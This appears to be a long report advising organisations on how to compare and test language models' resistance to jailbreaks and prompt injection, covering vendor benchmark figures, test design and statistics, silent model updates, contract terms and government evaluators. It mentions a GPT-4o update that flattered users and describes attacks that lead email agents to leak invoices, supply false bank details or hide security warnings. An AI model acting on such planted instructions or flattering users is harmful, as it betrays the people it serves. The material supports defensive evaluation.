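Published evidence on jailbreaks is harder to compare. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions, based on offline tests and on internal and external attempts to break it. OpenAI separately reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its own set of cyber jailbreaks, while Sol refused 59%. That improvement is a good reason for an existing customer to upgrade, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between Astra and Claude,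 because Claude wasn't tested on the same jailbreaks.

Some jailbreak figures cover only one technique. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026, a new classifier blocked one jailbreak "in over 99% of cases". That jailbreak had prompted US export controls, so blocking it was worthwhile, but buyers can't tell from the figure how the model would fare against the next technique.

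Developers and attackers can also disagree about whether a jailbreak has worked. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher shared apparent jailbreaks of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from that model and the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Anthropic may have been right, but it was judging the outputs of a model it sells, and a success rate depends on who decides what counts as harmful.

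The results of conversation tests also depend on the product. In longer conversations about child safety, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 84% of the time (±6 points) over the API without a system prompt, and 100% of the time on claude.ai. A school that buys through the API should use the 84% figure until it has written and tested its own system prompt.

Reflection AI's report on Beam is clearer than most about the limits of its main test. The fixed message that never worked on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also failed in all 560 attempts on a second set of tasks, but Reflection warns that this doesn't show that other attacks would always fail. Every model ran in Reflection's own agent software, so the scores aren't comparable with published AgentDojo results.

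That software can add a short instruction to treat whatever the tools return as data and ignore any commands in it. With the instruction on, the success rate fell from 43.4% to 1.1% against Inkling 1T and from 32.5% to 5.2% against GPT-OSS-120B, so Inkling went from being the easier of the two to hijack to being the harder. The success rate also varied with the choice of tasks. Without the instruction, the message hijacked Muse Glimmer 3.0% of the time on the first set of tasks and 17.0% on the second.

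Reflection also commissioned an adaptive test from Gray Swan, in which an attacker called Shade had up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Individual attempts to hijack Beam rarely worked, but at least one succeeded in most scenarios. Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, and Reflection advises caution in comparing the results across models. An attacker trained against Beam might have done better.

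The most useful figure on Google's models in these documents is Gemini 3.7 Flash's 9.2% on Gray Swan's benchmark, which comes from a competitor's card. Google has newer models, and PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes itself as the only known benchmark to record successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security company promoting its own test, but if it is right, a buyer who checked every other known benchmark would have seen no successful attacks on a model that attackers can break.

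The table shows which of these results a buyer can reasonably compare. The percentages are attack success rates unless marked otherwise.

| Results | Conditions | Can a buyer compare them? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, 1.0%; Gemini 3.7 Flash, 9.2% | Same Gray Swan attacks, 15 tries, reasoning on; other safeguards may differ | Yes, with some caution |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 0.0%; Beam, 3.1% | Same fixed message, one try, protective instruction off | Yes, for this message |
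| GPT-6 Astra, 91.5% refused; GPT-5.6 Sol, 59% refused | Same set of cyber jailbreaks, run by OpenAI | Yes, for those jailbreaks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.77%; Fable 5.1, 56.87% | Different attackers and scenarios | No |
| Beam, 3.1%; Fable 5.1, 1.0% | One try with a fixed message; 15 tries with attacks from contests | No |
| Fable 5, 0.41% in June and 9.70% in September | Answers from Opus 4.8 included in September, and probably other changes | No |

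Anthropic's figures here are from September, and it released Fable 5.2 in November. The new model's card has a separate section on prompt injection, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A buyer considering that model should start with that section.

### What a vendor's figure is still worth

Published figures still have some use. If a buyer has no test of its own, it helps to know that Gray Swan's attacks succeeded nine times as often against one model as against another. The developer decides whether to publish such a result, but it doesn't write the attacks or run the test.

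Buyers can also learn from detailed system cards which uses are risky. Anthropic's published results for Claude Opus 4.6, summarised by VentureBeat, were broken down by setting, number of attack attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. A developer that only wanted to look good could have published the coding result alone. A buyer who read the card could have chosen to use Opus 4.6 for coding but not for operating a computer.

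One argument is that buyers can also learn from a developer's decision not to publish. Suppose buyers assume that a model with no published result is average. Developers whose models did better than average will then publish, so the remaining models will be average or worse. When buyers lower their assumption to match, the best of the remaining developers will have a reason to publish too. This repeats until only the developer with the worst result has a reason not to publish.

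Buyers can treat missing results as a bad sign only if every developer has run the same test and buyers know it. A small developer may have published nothing because it never paid for a test. Large developers can pick the tests that suit them. If four equally robust models take ten independent tests, each has a 94% chance of coming first in at least one (1 − 0.75^10). All four developers could then probably advertise a first place without misreporting anything.

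Buyers also influence what developers disclose. Anthropic didn't have to publish the 91% for Opus 5. If buyers hold that figure against it while accepting a competitor's 3% from an easier test, they give every developer a reason to stop testing against strong attackers. Buyers would do better to ask the competitor how its model performs against an equally strong attacker. A developer's willingness to answer is some evidence of how seriously it takes the problem, though weaker than the result.

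Buyers can use published figures from a shared test to remove a clearly weak model from a shortlist and to identify risky uses. The figures are much less helpful for choosing between two models with similar results, or when the buyer's product is unlike anything in the test.

### How a buyer could run its own test

Suppose a manufacturer wants an assistant that reads suppliers' emails, looks up invoices and sends replies, and has shortlisted two models. It should first build a copy of the assistant with an invented mailbox and invoices. The copy should have the same permissions, filters, system prompt and reasoning setting as the real product, and access the model by the same route. The company should use a pinned version if it can, and log which model answers each request in case a filter sends some requests to another model.

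Next, the company should ask what a stranger who can send it email might want. The attacker could try to get copies of invoices, have the assistant give a customer false bank details, or make it hide a security warning. Past incidents are a good source of ideas. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an attacker could extract data without the user doing anything. PromptArmor bases its scenarios on real attacks and ordinary business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The manufacturer would learn much more from thirty different scenarios than from one scenario in thirty wordings.

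The company could begin with known attacks, using CAISI's improved version of AgentDojo. This can quickly identify a bad model, since one that fails against old attacks is unlikely to resist new ones. Passing is much weaker evidence, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 11% showed. Someone with the right skills, or an automated attacker, should then write attacks for each candidate, with the same number of hours and attempts for both. The attackers should develop their attacks on some scenarios and be scored on others, as in CAISI's study, so that the result doesn't depend on tricks that work on only one email.

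The company should write down what counts as a successful attack before testing begins. Where possible, a program should check the mailbox for whether the invoice left the company. The attack should count even if the assistant tells the user about it afterwards. The company should record both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success, and keep serious harms separate from trivial ones. If it is testing for jailbreaks and uses an AI judge, a person should check a sample of the verdicts on each model.

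A robustness test also needs to measure how well the assistant does its ordinary work, because an assistant that often fails to act can resist attacks without being useful. In Reflection's tests, the fixed message hijacked Nemotron 3 Ultra only 1.2% of the time on the first set of tasks, less than half as often as Beam. But when nobody was attacking, Nemotron completed only 60.8% of those tasks and 21.7% of the second set. Reflection points out that Nemotron's low attack success rate is partly due to its failure to act at all.

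### What a clean result means

Suppose 300 attacks on one of the models all fail. If the true success rate is *p* and the attacks are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. The company can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. Dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives approximately the same limit, so if 1,000 attacks all failed, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

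Attempts are often not independent. If the 300 attempts consist of ten at each of 30 scenarios, a model that resists the first attempt at a scenario may be likely to resist the other nine. In the worst case, the company has made only 30 observations, and up to about 10% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. In Anthropic's test of browser agents, for example, none of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded with its full safeguards on. Those attempts covered 110 scenarios, so the upper limit on the success rate is about 2.7% if each scenario counts as one observation, compared with just under 0.3% if each attempt does.

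The calculation also assumes that future attackers will resemble the ones in the test. If the manufacturer's attackers were novices using stock texts, 300 failed attempts would be weak evidence that an expert would fail too. More attempts of the same kind would reduce the statistical uncertainty but wouldn't show how a better attacker would do, so past a certain point the company would learn more by paying for one.

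A small difference between two models' results may be due to chance. Suppose a company tries 300 attacks on each model, and three succeed against one and none against the other. If the two were equally robust, all three successes would still fall on the same model one time in four, so the result is weak evidence of a real difference. Six successes to none would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. A little over 100 independent tries per model would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as that between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Arena, but the company would need more than 2,300 per model to tell a 1% rate from a 2% rate reliably.

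### Cost and permission

Access to the models is usually a cheap part of testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A try that uses 50,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens (invented figures) would cost 52 cents, so 300 tries would cost $156 and 2,300 about $1,200. An automated attacker's own token use adds to the cost, and a long task that reads many documents could cost several times as much.

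Staff time costs more. CAISI's staff spent several days just improving AgentDojo, which already had its environments and tasks. If the manufacturer needs a specialist for ten days at $1,500 a day, again an invented figure, the bill is $15,000, not including time spent fixing bugs in the simulated mailbox. That is reasonable for an assistant that can send payments or customer records. It would be hard to justify for one that only summarises newsletters, and a small firm might do better to use published results and restrict what the assistant can do. Firms with similar products could also share a test, as long as they kept the attacks private.

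A buyer should read the provider's terms before testing, and get written permission for anything they don't clearly allow. Permission is easier to get for tests of hidden instructions, because the buyer can use its own account, invented data and harmless substitutes for malicious programs. Jailbreak tests involve repeatedly asking for dangerous material, which may look just like abuse to the provider.

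Being mistaken for an abuser could also skew the results, because OpenAI treats accounts it assesses as higher risk more conservatively. A company that sends hundreds of jailbreaks from one account might test a stricter system than its customers or a new attacker would encounter. The company could ask OpenAI to confirm that the test account will be treated like an ordinary one.

Vendors may attach conditions to permission to test. Anthropic now requires external evaluations of its models to run with its blocking classifiers on. This suits a buyer who will use the same classifiers, but makes it harder to learn how the model would behave if an attack got past them. Buyers can settle such questions most easily before signing, when they can still make a trial with agreed attacks a condition of the contract.

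## Whether test results still hold after the model changes

A trial before signing shows only how a model behaved at the time. The provider can later change the model, the filters around it or the software that runs it under the same product name, and may not tell customers. A buyer who chose a model for its robustness therefore needs to know which parts of the tested product will stay the same, for how long, and how to detect changes to them.

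### What can change under the same name

The most obvious change is a new version of the model under the same name. Anthropic released one Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and another in October, distinguished only by the date in the full model ID. A buyer who asked a supplier for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" could therefore have received either. According to CAISI, the October version resisted the attacks then in use significantly better than the June one.

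In a finished product, the provider also writes hidden instructions, which it can edit without changing the model's weights. These instructions can matter a good deal. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 did better in long conversations about child safety on claude.ai, which has such instructions, than through the API without them.

Filters can change just as quickly. In July, Anthropic's new classifier blocked a jailbreak that had worked on Claude Fable 5. By August, a June test against that jailbreak would have understated the model's robustness to it.

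Changes to default settings are easier to overlook. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 operating a computer succeeded about 20 times as often with reasoning off as with it on. If a provider reduced the default amount of reasoning to save computing power, customers who had never chosen a setting could become easier to attack. They can avoid this by setting the reasoning effort in each request.

Requests may also go to a different model. Anthropic's cyber filter sends some requests to the older Opus 4.8. Microsoft sells a router that picks a model for each request from a list that Microsoft updates. InfoQ (2026) reports that the list now includes Opus 4.8, although customers must deploy Claude models separately before the router can select them. A company that uses a router should test every model that might answer, or restrict the router to models it has tested.

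Finally, the provider can change the software and hardware that run the model. Such changes are usually meant to make it faster or cheaper, but they can alter its answers.

### What a pinned version fixes

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that each model ID refers to one fixed set of weights and one configuration, and that an updated model gets a new ID. This also applies to recent IDs without a date, such as claude-opus-5, which customers might mistake for a name that always points to the newest version. But the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (which turns the model's probabilities into words) can change while the ID stays the same, and Anthropic says these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

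Much of a model's robustness can fall under that exception. In Gray Swan's coding test, Anthropic's probes reduced the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 91% to 18%. A customer whose product depends on such probes could stay on the same model ID and still see its robustness rise or fall sharply if Anthropic altered them.

The other providers' commitments also mainly cover the model. Microsoft says that the weights of a generally available model are fixed and that security patches to the software running it do not affect outputs. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change". OpenAI offers dated snapshots of many models, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but also offers names whose underlying model changes over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* records four updates to the model behind chat-latest between late June and late November 2026, and recommends other models for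 production use.

A pinned version is also temporary. The table shows the normal notice periods and what happens when a model retires.

| Route | Notice before retirement | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Fail |
| Anthropic's API | At least 60 days | Fail |
| Google's Gemini API | At least 2 weeks for previews | May go to a newer model |
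| Microsoft, standard deployments | At least 60 days; 30 for previews | Fail or go to a newer model, depending on the model and the customer's setting |

A failed request forces the customer to choose a replacement, while an automatic upgrade keeps the product running on a model the customer may never have tested. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft moved standard deployments of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1, which it had not previously offered in that deployment type. Customers can opt out of such upgrades for released models, but their deployments then stop working when the model retires. They can also switch back to the previous major version until it retires.

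Retirement dates also depend on the platform through which an organisation uses the model. Microsoft planned to retire the November 2024 version of GPT-4o on 1 October 2026, while OpenAI will keep it on its own API until 14 January 2027. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives Claude's retirement dates for the platforms Anthropic operates, but Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service set their own. Government customers may have less choice, because Microsoft's government clouds typically offer one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new version is introduced.

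Customers sometimes get less notice of a model's shutdown than they expect. In October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although it promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. It listed neither reason. A user on the OpenAI Developer Community forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

Buyers of finished products have even less control. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep it available to developers through the API. If a company tests a model through the API so that its staff can use it in ChatGPT, those staff can therefore lose access to the tested model long before API customers do.

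Claude Opus 4.5 did best in the Arena, but Anthropic announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire the model on 22 January, 60 days later, and recommended Opus 5.5 instead. A buyer who chose Opus 4.5 because only 0.5% of attacks succeeded against it will need new evidence for whichever model replaces it.

### When providers changed their models

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. But the share of harmful questions it answered when given a common jailbreak prompt also fell, from 78% to 31%, while GPT-3.5's share barely moved, from 100% to 96%. A buyer who monitored only accuracy would have missed GPT-4's improvement in robustness. These figures describe old versions, though, and results for one jailbreak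 are weak evidence about others.

The best-known rollback concerned quality and safety rather than resistance to attackers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI changed the hidden instructions to limit the damage, then started restoring the earlier version on 28 April. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its pre-release tests had looked good but that none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Similarly, customers' regression tests won't reveal that an assistant has become easier to hijack if they check only whether it still sorts invoices correctly.

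Changes can also be accidental. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described three infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting. The postmortem is about answer quality and gives no reason to think that attackers benefited, but it shows that customers on an unchanged model ID can get different behaviour without the provider intending it.

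OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had a similar fault in 2026. On 25 September, three days after releasing them, OpenAI fixed a bug that had impaired their understanding of images, but did not change the models' names. OpenAI said that the fix improved computer use and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. This was again a quality problem, but agents that operate a computer read screenshots, which can contain attackers' text, so the results of a security test run in those first three days might not hold for the repaired model.

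Google's replacement of Gemini 3.7 Flash is the clearest recent problem for robustness evidence. On Gray Swan's larger benchmark, 3.7 Flash had the best result of any model not made by Anthropic, with a 9.2% attack success rate within 15 tries. The model became generally available on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, Google deprecated it and began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company that had chosen 3.7 Flash for its robustness was now using a model the 9.2% figure did not apply to. Its software would have kept working, so it might not have noticed the change unless it read the changelog.

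Google announced the switch to Gemini 3.8 Flash in its changelog on the day it took effect. The new model may be more robust. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, resisted attacks much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the customer needs a test of the new model to know.

### Why updates cut both ways

CAISI's work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows why old attacks are a poor test of how a new version will fare against someone who studies it. The October 2024 model did better than the June version on known attacks, but usually fell to new ones written for it. These results don't show that the update made the model weaker, because CAISI did not put the same effort into developing new attacks against the June version, which might have done just as badly or worse.

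A buyer who wants to know how an update has affected robustness should run both old and new attacks on both versions. Old attacks on the new version show whether known weaknesses remain. New attacks on the old version show how far attackers have advanced since the first test. New attacks on the new version give the closest estimate of the risk the buyer would face after upgrading, provided the attackers spent as much effort on the new version as on the old one.

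Staying on an old version is also risky. The model itself doesn't change, but people share attacks, and attackers have plenty of time to practise on a model that stays available for over a year. Newer attacks may partly explain why Opus 5 did worse on Gray Swan's second benchmark than on its first, although the test had changed in other ways too. A company that reran only its original tests would get similar results and might wrongly conclude that its risk hadn't changed.

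Buyers need a fixed set of attacks to detect changes in the product. They also need a second set, with new attacks added over time, to track attackers' progress. If they combined the two, it would be hard to tell why a score had risen.

### How buyers can detect a change

The simplest approach is a regression test, in which the company regularly sends the product the same attacks and ordinary tasks, with the same settings, and compares the results. The attacks should go through the whole product, including its filters, because a classifier that activates only on suspicious requests could change completely without affecting the answers to harmless ones.

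Small changes in robustness are expensive to detect this way. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the attack success rates of the old and new versions. The approximate number of independent attempts needed on each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For rates of 1% and 2%, each version needs 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 attempts. At the 52 cents per attempt worked out earlier, testing both would cost about $2,400. A company that tried only 300 attacks on each version would detect this doubling about one time in six at best.

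Detecting larger changes takes far fewer attempts, about 280 per version for a rise from 1% to 5% and about 100 for a rise from 1% to 10%. Running identical attacks on both versions can also reduce the number needed, because the company can then compare results attack by attack. In the most favourable case, where every attack that beat the old version also beats the new one, about 800 attacks would be enough to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. In practice the reduction will be smaller, since the same attack can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

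Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. A company that runs a weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 93% chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.95^52). It should set a stricter threshold for routine checks, or respond to an alarm by running a larger test before accusing the supplier.

Detecting that a model has changed takes a company much less effort than measuring its robustness. *You've Changed* (2025) collects large samples of a model's answers to a set of prompts at different times, then compares them using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 40% of January's answers and 60% of March's were shorter than 100 words, the gap at that length would be 0.20. With 500 answers in each sample, a largest gap above about 0.09 would occur by chance only 5% of the time, so the company could be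 confident that the answers had changed. When several models share the work, the method can also detect a change in the proportion each handles, which would be useful to a customer whose provider routes requests between models.

Some APIs return the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that simple statistics on these probabilities could reveal a change as small as a single step of further training. However, not all providers supply them, and they are not available for GPT-6 Astra.

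*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by searching for "border inputs", prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two answers. On these prompts, a tiny change in the model can noticeably alter how often it gives each answer. The method uses only the returned text, yet it matched the accuracy of methods that use probabilities, at one-thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only approach.

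The method may be less sensitive on the newest models because it works best at low temperature, where a model chooses its most likely next word almost every time. Customers cannot set the temperature on GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic has removed the setting from the latest version of its API, and Google has deprecated it. Buyers can still compare large samples of ordinary answers, but this costs more.

None of these methods shows whether a model has become easier to attack. A change in writing style could trigger an alarm without affecting security, and a weaker filter could go unnoticed because ordinary answers stay the same. The methods are most useful for deciding when to retest. A company might compare harmless answers every day, run a fixed set of a few hundred attacks each month, and save the expensive adaptive test for upgrades and unexplained alarms.

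A company that expects to retest an old version should also set up its test account early. Microsoft closes a released model to new customers 12 months after launch, and it treats each subscription as a separate customer. A company that opened a new subscription for testing after that date could not deploy the version it was still using elsewhere. Since September 2026, Google has limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them.

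### What a contract can require

The US General Services Administration's (GSA) AI clause is a useful source of wording. In its March 2026 draft, GSA told contractors to use "reasonable effort" to give the government "comprehensive concurrent access to any successor model" before withdrawing or replacing an existing one. It set the minimum evaluation period at 30 days for major versions and 15 for minor ones. The law firm PilieroMazza reports that the June revision kept these periods and added a requirement to give notice of routine model updates.

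Thirty days is enough for a ten-day specialist test like the one described earlier, if the agency has its scenarios ready. Fifteen days is tight, and a provider's "minor" label doesn't show how much a version's robustness has changed. But the draft let an agency and a contractor agree on different change-management terms for a particular order, so an agency buying an assistant that can send email could ask for more time.

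The draft also required the contractor to give notice within seven days of identifying any change that "materially increases output bias or decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" in ways that affect lawful use or the quality of outputs, and to describe the change, its purpose and how it had evaluated it. PilieroMazza reports that the June revision still required notice when bias or safety got worse. Because the seven days in the March draft started when the contractor identified the change, a contractor that never tested for hijacking might never have had anything to report. A buyer can close this gap by requiring the supplier to run an agreed set of attacks after each update.

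The draft also required contractors to record which model a system had chosen, and why, when the system used intermediate steps. This record would help with routing, because an agency could check whether the model answering was the one it had tested.

Suppliers object that they may not be able to keep such promises. Many federal contractors build on models they don't own, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argues that these firms lack the technical access or bargaining power to make a developer comply. The coalition, which represents companies that sell to the government, wanted contractors to be protected from liability when a developer refuses to cooperate, and to have to make only commercially reasonable efforts to obtain what they need from one. The objection is reasonable, since a reseller cannot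 report an update it doesn't know about, but the buyer knows even less. If neither can get a commitment from the developer, the buyer should assume the test results will go out of date and plan to repeat the tests.

Developers have better reasons to resist a general ban on unannounced changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that providers may modify a model in response to new jailbreaks, or change the serving software for performance. Making a provider wait 30 days before fixing a filter would leave customers exposed to a known attack, and describing the fix in advance could help attackers find the weakness. OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to retire models faster for safety, security or compliance reasons. Running old models also takes up computing capacity, which is why Anthropic says it retires them.

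A reasonable contract can separate urgent fixes from planned replacements. The provider could patch filters at once and tell customers within a few days that protection had changed, without publishing details that would help an attacker. Before a planned change to the model's weights, it would give notice, let the customer test the new version beside the old one, and keep the customer on the old version until testing finished or a fixed date passed. A change to the default reasoning settings, a new model in a router's list, or a move to another cloud should also trigger a retest.

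The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals*, written for public procurement teams, recommends including rollback procedures in contracts. If these are to cover robustness, the contract needs to define what would justify a rollback. A buyer that runs 300 independent attacks on each version could reliably enforce a clause triggered by a rise in the attack success rate from 1% to 5%, but would often miss a rise to 2%. The old version must also still be available, and it may contain the weakness that the update was meant to fix. If neither version is acceptable, the buyer can temporarily restrict what the agent may do, such as by requiring approval for every outgoing email until it has tested a replacement.

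## What independent evaluators can and cannot tell a buyer

Each company that retests its assistant after an update repeats work that other customers of the same model are doing. A government institute could do much of that work once for everyone, with deeper access to the models than any customer gets. Britain and the United States both have such an institute, but they work mainly with developers and other officials and publish little that would help a company choose between, say, Claude and Gemini.

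### What UK AISI tests, and with what access

The UK AI Security Institute has tested advanced models since November 2023 and released its first public analysis of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report draws on work with more than 30 systems, including attempts to bypass the safeguards that developers use to prevent misuse. The testers posed as malicious users and looked for universal jailbreaks. They found one for every system they tested, and the jailbroken models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

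Experts have probably broken every model on a company's list of candidates, so asking whether each one has been broken won't shorten the list. The company would learn more by asking how much work each break took. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that produced answers about biological misuse. On the second, getting such answers took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, or about 40 times the effort.

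The institute's finding would be valuable to a buyer who knew which systems it covered, but the institute calls them Model A and Model B, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer improved its own product or did better than a rival. The institute says it meant to show trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers".

Developers take part voluntarily, and they give testers far more access than they give customers. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI worked with UK AISI between May and August 2025 on the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with no guardrails, internal policy guidance, and access to the models it uses to monitor safety. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to Claude at several stages of development and to the classifiers that block jailbreaks.

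With this access, testers can find weaknesses sooner than an outsider would and can see whether a failure lies in the model or in a filter. But some of the systems they attack are prototypes, which may differ from the products customers later buy. The UK AI Security Institute also describes helping developers find and fix vulnerabilities as a key part of its work. Customers benefit from the fixes, even if they never hear about them, but they see only an anonymised trend rather than the detailed findings given to the developer.

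### How to read the forty-fold difference

UK AISI's comparison rests on one test of each system, so luck may have played a part. Suppose two systems were equally strong and an expert had the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour of work. The chance that one search would take at least *r* times as long as the other is then 2/(1 + *r*). For *r* = 40 this is about 5%, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. For *r* = 5 it is 33%, so if the institute ever publishes named results, a fivefold difference between two single tests would be weak evidence that one system is stronger.

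Even the stronger system would not have cost an attacker much to break. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, the seven hours of expert work would cost $1,400, compared with about $33 for the ten minutes spent on the weaker system. If the attacker posts the jailbreak online, others can use it without having to find it themselves. How long the protection lasts therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices and blocks new jailbreaks, which a test of this kind doesn't measure.

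The seven hours are also a poor guide to other kinds of misuse. Biological misuse is among the kinds developers guard against most heavily, and UK AISI often found it much easier to jailbreak models for other purposes. Models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A shop that worries about its chatbot writing fake bank login pages shouldn't assume that a model with strong biological safeguards will refuse to write them.

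The Trends Report is more useful for deciding what to ask a supplier. UK AISI attributes the strength of a system's safeguards mostly to how much effort its developer put into them and which systems the developer chose to give the most advanced protections. A buyer should therefore ask whether the model on offer has the protections that the developer advertises. The buyer can't infer this from the model's general ability. In data from an earlier Gray Swan contest, UK AISI found about as weak a link between capability and robustness as Dziemian and colleagues did in the Arena.

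The institute's work does sometimes reach buyers with the models named, but through other people's publications, such as Anthropic's system cards and the paper on the Arena. In July 2026 the institute also assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, jointly with CAISI, its American counterpart. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a complete, working attack.

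A security team that wants a model for testing its own defences could use that comparison. It is much less useful to a company worried about hijacking, because a model can be very good at attacking software and still be easy to fool with a planted instruction. But a high score does mean that a hijacked agent could do more damage, which is a reason to be stricter about the tools the agent can use.

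### How CAISI became CAISSI and stopped publishing

The American institute used to be the more useful of the two for buyers. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and later became CAISI. In 2025 it compared named models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, including on resistance to hijacking. It evaluated another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026, according to its parent body, NIST.

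This work became much less certain in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal story of 9 June, based on unnamed sources. According to the story, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. The officials expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

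Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter to Cairncross and another White House official. He pointed out that businesses could use CAISI's research on DeepSeek to avoid unsafe models (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He defended publication partly as a service to buyers, though he mentioned only Chinese models as ones to avoid.

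The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, six weeks after the reported order, so the pause was not complete. Officials may have meant it to cover only the American models that developers submit before release. Or they may have made an exception for a project with Britain, or for a Chinese model whose abilities they wanted to make public. The assessment covered cyber capability, so a company comparing models for resistance to attack still had no new results.

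By November the institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST was serving as acting director.

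Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. Both could happen. A better-funded institute that published only welcome results could mislead buyers more than one that published nothing.

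CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, which limits how often it can test. If a thorough adaptive test cost $100,000 per model (a made-up figure), testing ten models every quarter would cost $4 million a year. That is two-fifths of CAISSI's budget and about a twentieth of UK AISI's. The smaller budget probably doesn't explain why CAISSI stopped publishing, because publishing the results of tests already run would cost either institute very little.

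### Executive Order 14409 and the classified tests

President Trump signed the executive order behind the pause, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order makes an important part of government testing secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that it directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Models above a certain threshold become "covered frontier models". If the developer agrees, the government then has up to 30 days to examine each one before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

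Even if the government published these results, most buyers would need different information. An electricity company wants to know whether a stranger could take over its assistant, while the classified tests measure how much the model could help someone attack an electricity company. A buyer who heard that a model was "covered" would learn that it was very capable, but not how easily attackers could control it.

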